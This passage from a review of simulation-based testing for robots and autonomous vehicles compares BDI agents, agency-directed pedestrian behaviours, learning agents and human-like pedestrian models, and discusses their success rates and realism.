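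The running times matter less. The model checker was often much faster than the agents and occasionally much slower, and Eder and her co-authors complain that nobody can predict which it will be. At its slowest rate, the model checker would take about 50 minutes for 91 formulas, while the agents need 11 minutes for 131 tests. Simulating 160 tests can take more than 13 hours with either method.

### Outside evidence and the authors' own limits

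No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments, although the Bristol team put its simulators, models and test data online. In a review of the field, Chur and colleagues considered 247 papers on robot testing. They described the July paper's method in one sentence and did not assess its results. They also found that robot testing is often ad hoc and that the lack of common standards makes studies hard to compare.

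*Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2022) reviews 195 studies and lists BDI models among the common ways to describe how such systems behave. Many of the studies had no rigorous measure of effectiveness. Most of the others relied on generic measures, such as the number of failures, and very few gave evidence that a method works in industry. The Bristol experiments did better than many of these studies because they reported several kinds of coverage and a baseline, but they also relied heavily on counts of failing tests.

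The experiments also have only one set of tests per method. Huck and colleagues ran each version of their search ten times, and with 300 simulations their random search found between 9 and 24 hazardous behaviours. With that much variation, a single run per method can't distinguish close results, such as six failing tests from seven in home care.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two case studies, and they wanted to try the method on industrial-sized code and richer interactions between people and robots. They also noted that tests computed in advance work only while the robot and its surroundings match the model. They thought tests for robots that learn and adapt would have to be generated during the simulation, and they planned to let the agents respond to the robot as it runs.

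## Agency-directed testing of self-driving vehicles, and the realism of simulated people

In 2016, the group fixed every test before the simulation started. Fixing tests in advance is a bigger problem with a car, because it keeps adjusting to the traffic around it. A pedestrian who steps out two seconds too early or too late doesn't test the car's reactions. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) therefore moved the agents into the simulation. The agents perceive the vehicle as it drives and act to bring about the situation an engineer wants to test. The team, which included Eder and Pipe, called this agency-directed testing.

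The aim was to make rare situations occur often in tests. The team cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than American traffic does. A fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive that far, and few of the miles would contain anything worth testing.

### The pedestrian experiment

The car was required to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps into its path, provided it still has time to brake or steer. At 9 metres per second (about 20 mph), the car needs 12 m to stop. If someone steps out closer than that, the collision is unavoidable and reveals little about the software. The team therefore counted a test as successful when a pedestrian entered the zone just beyond the stopping distance, 12 to 21 m ahead of the car. If nobody enters the zone, the run doesn't check the requirement.

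The simulated road was straight and 99 m long, with two lanes and a pavement on each side, on a grid of 1.5 m cells. In each one-second step, or tick, the car moved six cells and a pedestrian about one. The car left the map after 11 ticks, so the pedestrians had little time. Between one and 20 of them started at random places on the pavement, and the team reused the same starting places for every behaviour to keep the comparison fair. They programmed four behaviours in Jason and ran each one 1,000 times:

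- **Random:** at every tick, stand still or take a step in a random direction.
- **Constrained random:** walk along the pavement and cross at a random moment.
- **Proximity:** walk along the pavement and cross when the car is within 15 cells.
- **Election:** as for proximity, but only the pedestrian nearest the car crosses.

These are the results with three pedestrians:

| Behaviour | Lines of code | Successful tests | Processor time | Ticks to a successful test |
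|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23 | 42.7% | 0.09 s | 9.11 |
| Constrained random | 82 | 56.0% | 0.08 s | 8.83 |
| Proximity | 86 | 85.5% | 0.37 s | 6.79 |
| Election | 235 | 71.7% | 0.49 s | 6.59 |

With 1,000 runs per behaviour, random variation moves these success rates by only about three percentage points, so the differences are real. Proximity took four more lines of code than constrained random and raised the success rate by almost 30 points. Election took another 149 lines but succeeded less often than proximity, because it gives one pedestrian one attempt while proximity lets several try. Chance and colleagues sensibly concluded that a simpler agent may be the better choice.

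Most of the gain therefore came from a single rule, "if the car is near, cross", which hardly requires beliefs, desires and intentions. The rule also has much of the answer built in, because its trigger distance of 15 cells (22.5 m) is just past the far edge of the target zone. A faster car with a longer stopping distance would need a different trigger distance. The team called the directed agents more robust to changes of scene, but only the pedestrians' starting positions changed between scenes.

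The advantage also shrinks as the number of pedestrians grows. With one pedestrian, the directed behaviours succeeded more than twice as often as the random one. From about ten pedestrians the gap largely closes, because with that many people moving at random, someone is usually in the zone.

The extra processor time that proximity pedestrians use matters little once the simulator is realistic. If the averages in the table hold for failed runs too, random pedestrians need about 21 ticks and 0.21 seconds of processor time per successful test, and proximity pedestrians need about 8 ticks and 0.43 seconds. Simulating 13 fewer ticks saves more than the extra 0.22 seconds if each tick takes more than about 0.02 seconds to simulate. For comparison, the handover simulator of Webster and colleagues took more than a second to simulate one second.

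The bigger limitation is that the car drove straight ahead at a constant speed. To keep the comparison simple, the team also ignored whether tests passed or failed, so the experiment measures how often pedestrians reach a situation but provides no evidence about finding faults. The argument for agents that respond to the vehicle also depends on the vehicle responding to them. With this car, responsive agents weren't strictly necessary, because anyone who knows its speed can work out in advance when each pedestrian should step out.

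### Learning agents and a real controller

In the conference talk *Automated Approaches to Test Generation in Simulation-based Verification*, Chance (2022) added a pedestrian that learns when to cross. The pedestrian uses a form of Q-learning that describes the scene by a few features, such as whether the car is moving towards it, and it learned within about ten runs. It succeeded in 94.4% of tests, with 251 lines of code, 1.71 seconds of processor time and 7.31 ticks. Its success rate was nine percentage points higher than the proximity rule's, but it used nearly five times the processor time. An engineer could also give the agent a new goal instead of working out a new trigger distance, which would be the more interesting benefit. Chance mentioned this but gave no results for a second requirement.

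The team also had a program learn good starting positions from earlier successes. This improved the success rate by 5.0% for random pedestrians, 10.8% for proximity and 13.3% for election. Processor time for the two directed behaviours, proximity and election, rose by 52% and 41% respectively.

Finally, the team moved the trained agents into CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator, and ran them against the real controller of a driverless passenger pod. The first experiment had lacked a vehicle with actual control software. But Chance gave no count of failures or faults from the CARLA runs, so they show that the agents can work with a real controller but show little about how well the agents test it.

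### Steering tests while they run

In the position paper *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Eder, Huang and Peleska develop the idea further for self-driving cars, trains and aircraft. They propose two layers of testing and illustrate them with the controller of an autonomous freight train, which can accelerate, coast or brake.

The first layer tests software components with complete test suites. A suite is complete if, under stated assumptions, every faulty program fails at least one test and every correct program passes them all. For the train controller, the researchers sorted the possible inputs into 28 classes and reduced its behaviour to six states. About 600 tests of at most four steps each were then enough.

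These short tests check the logic thoroughly, but their steps don't form a journey. In one test, the train sets off, is almost at its destination a step later, and is then far away again. The second layer therefore tests whole journeys, many of them in parallel, mostly in simulation but some on the real train.

A coordinator agent directs this second layer. It tracks which transitions in the model of the controller the journeys have covered, and assigns steps that would cover any missing ones to the agents running the tests. Other agents simulate the physical surroundings or operate the test equipment on the real train. The agents construct the tests while running them. For instance, the step that gives the train permission to continue may have to wait until the train has stopped. Eder and colleagues prefer this to preparing every test beforehand because there could be millions of tests,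 and because the engineers see passes and failures from the start.

The coordinator does much the same job as the 2016 verification agent, but with better information. It would use coverage of a model that the first layer of tests has already checked against the vehicle's software, rather than coverage of the agents' own plans.

Eder and colleagues offer an argument and a worked example, and leave evaluation to future work. They cite the pedestrian experiment as evidence that agents strengthen system tests, but it is weak evidence because it recorded no passes or failures. They also exclude systems too complex to model in full and software based on neural networks. This rules out much self-driving technology, so the train is a much easier case than a car in a city.

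### How lifelike the simulated people were

The simulated person of 2016, a floating head and hand, did only what an engineer had written into its plans. In the pedestrian experiment, Chance and colleagues tried to measure realism with a score. A pedestrian lost one point for every tick and five for every tick spent in the road, and gained 100 for entering the target zone. They reasoned that people mostly walk on pavements and cross roads quickly.

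This is a weak measure, partly because it rewards success as well as natural behaviour. In Chance's summary of the scores, pedestrians who took a random step every second scored 0.56, while those who walked along the pavement and then crossed scored 0.52. Few people watching would rank them that way. Neither the 2016 agent experiments nor the pedestrian experiment compared simulated people with recordings of real ones.

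The closest study to such a comparison is the handover study by Webster and colleagues, which included trials with the physical BERT2. Its simulated person had the same kind of floating head and hand but followed a sequence from a timed-automata model, so the study didn't test the BDI agents. Ten volunteers each did ten handovers after practising, and 88 of the 100 succeeded, compared with 80 out of 100 in the first simulations.

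That looks like a fair prediction, but the simulation didn't predict the causes correctly. The simulated robot dropped the object about one time in five, while the real one failed to keep its grip in only two of the 100 trials. In seven other trials the real robot didn't detect that the volunteer was pulling, and in three its motion tracking lost the object. The original simulation had produced neither of these sensing failures.

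The team attributed the missed pulls to volunteers who pulled more gently than the simulated person. They had no exact force measurements, so they lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 newton by trial and error until the failure rate looked right. After they also corrected the grip and the tracking, the success rate over 500 new simulations was 87.8%. The agreement is close partly because the team adjusted the simulator to match those same 100 handovers. They had no second group of volunteers to check it on.

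One safety-related difference remained after the tuning. A requirement limits the speed of the robot's hand when the robot is within 10 cm of the person. The physical trials checked this requirement 90 times, but the 500 simulations never did because the simulated person never got that close. This may be partly because the simulated person had no arms or torso.

The trials can't show how careless or distracted people behave either. Eight of the ten volunteers were roboticists, robotics students or a robotics entrepreneur, and all ten had instructions to complete the task. The volunteers were ready in every trial, so the trials never tested whether the robot keeps hold of the object when the person isn't ready. The group had no human data for the bored and inattentive people who made up much of the 2016 test set.

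The simulations' one clear success was exposing a fault that never appeared in the physical trials. In one of the 500 runs, the control code crashed because it couldn't reach the motion planner in time. At that rate, a set of 100 trials would miss the fault about four times in five.

### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Other groups have used simulated people for different purposes. Before their work on worker errors, Huck and colleagues built a virtual worker to search for accidents. *Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems* (2020), *In Compliance* magazine's reprint of their conference paper, describes a worker with 30 combinations of walking and leaning movements. A search algorithm tries sequences of eight movements and favours those that bring the worker close to a fast-moving robot.

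The team planted one safety flaw in each of three versions of a robot cell, such as a missing piece of fence, and ran each search ten times. The guided searches found the flaw in eight to ten runs, while a random search found it in three runs for two of the versions and eight for the other.

This approach searches for harm more directly than the Bristol agents do and needs no plans written in advance, but nothing keeps the worker's behaviour plausible. Huck and colleagues adapted an algorithm that normally favours likely actions, and they removed that preference because they wanted to find hazards however improbable.

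By contrast, *Challenging Human-Aware Robot Navigation with an Intelligent Human Simulation System*, from the French robotics laboratory LAAS, describes an autonomous simulated person that behaves sensibly, for testing how robots move around people. Developers can use it to repeat a scenario and measure the interaction while they debug. The paper still describes later trials with real people as mandatory.

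Generative AI offers new ways to create both test scenarios and simulated people. According to *PlannerForge* (2026), which uses language-model agents to test motion planners, most research on language models in driving tests is about generating scenarios. *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that collaborate with people, uses a generative motion model to animate its simulated co-workers. Its authors warn that these figures can't fully capture how variable and ambiguous real human behaviour is, and that the benchmark is no substitute for a real-world safety evaluation.

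### Pedestrians based on human data

Two studies from 2026 focused more on realism. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) used a model of how people perceive traffic, decide and move. Earlier work had checked this model against people in a driving simulator. Different settings of the model represent different individuals. At a zebra crossing, the simulated people crossed ahead of the car about 10% of the time when it was six seconds away and nearly always when it was 18 seconds away. CARLA's standard pedestrian showed no clear pattern and had several collisions, while the human-like one had none.

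The team, based at Leeds, then looked for danger without making anyone behave strangely. For each of 100 simulated individuals, a search varied only how far away the car was at the start. For eight of them it found encounters in which car and pedestrian passed the same point less than 1.5 seconds apart. The team used these eight encounters to tune the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop. For comparison, they also tuned it on random encounters with the same model and on an exaggerated jaywalker who may dash out, freeze or turn back. They then ran every version of the car against the same 100 human-like pedestrians:

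| Car tuned on | Average gap | Smallest gap | Runs with sudden braking | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalkers | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The car tuned on jaywalkers was safe but overcautious. It kept every gap above 1.5 seconds, but its delay was five times that of the car tuned on risky human-like encounters. The comparison favours the human-like model, since the final test used the same model and included the eight risky encounters. It also covers only one crossing, one pedestrian at a time and one setting of the car. Still, it shows why realism matters. An implausible test can reveal a real fault, such as a gripper that closes on a hand, but tuning a machine against implausible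 people may make it worse for people who behave normally.

In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pedestrian by reinforcement learning and gave it human limitations. It sees at most two approaching vehicles per lane, misjudges distances, reconsiders every 0.3 seconds and takes about a third of a second to act on a change of mind. It earns 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 if a vehicle hits it.

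This is almost the reverse of the Bristol score, which awarded 100 points for stepping out in front of the car. A pedestrian wants to cross the road, while a test agent has to create a difficult situation for the car, so a program rewarded for creating such situations won't necessarily behave like a pedestrian. The Leeds method avoids this conflict by keeping the pedestrian's aims unchanged and searching only for the person and the timing that cause trouble.

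The trained pedestrian reproduced ten patterns seen in real people, such as hesitating more in heavy traffic and accepting smaller gaps after a long wait. The team checked some of them over 6,000 simulated crossings and compared others with published data from human participants. The trends matched, but the exact times at which people started to cross did not, which the team attributed partly to different starting positions and less steady vehicle speeds. Even a half-second timing error would matter in a test where the target zone lies between 1.33 and 2.33 seconds ahead of the car.
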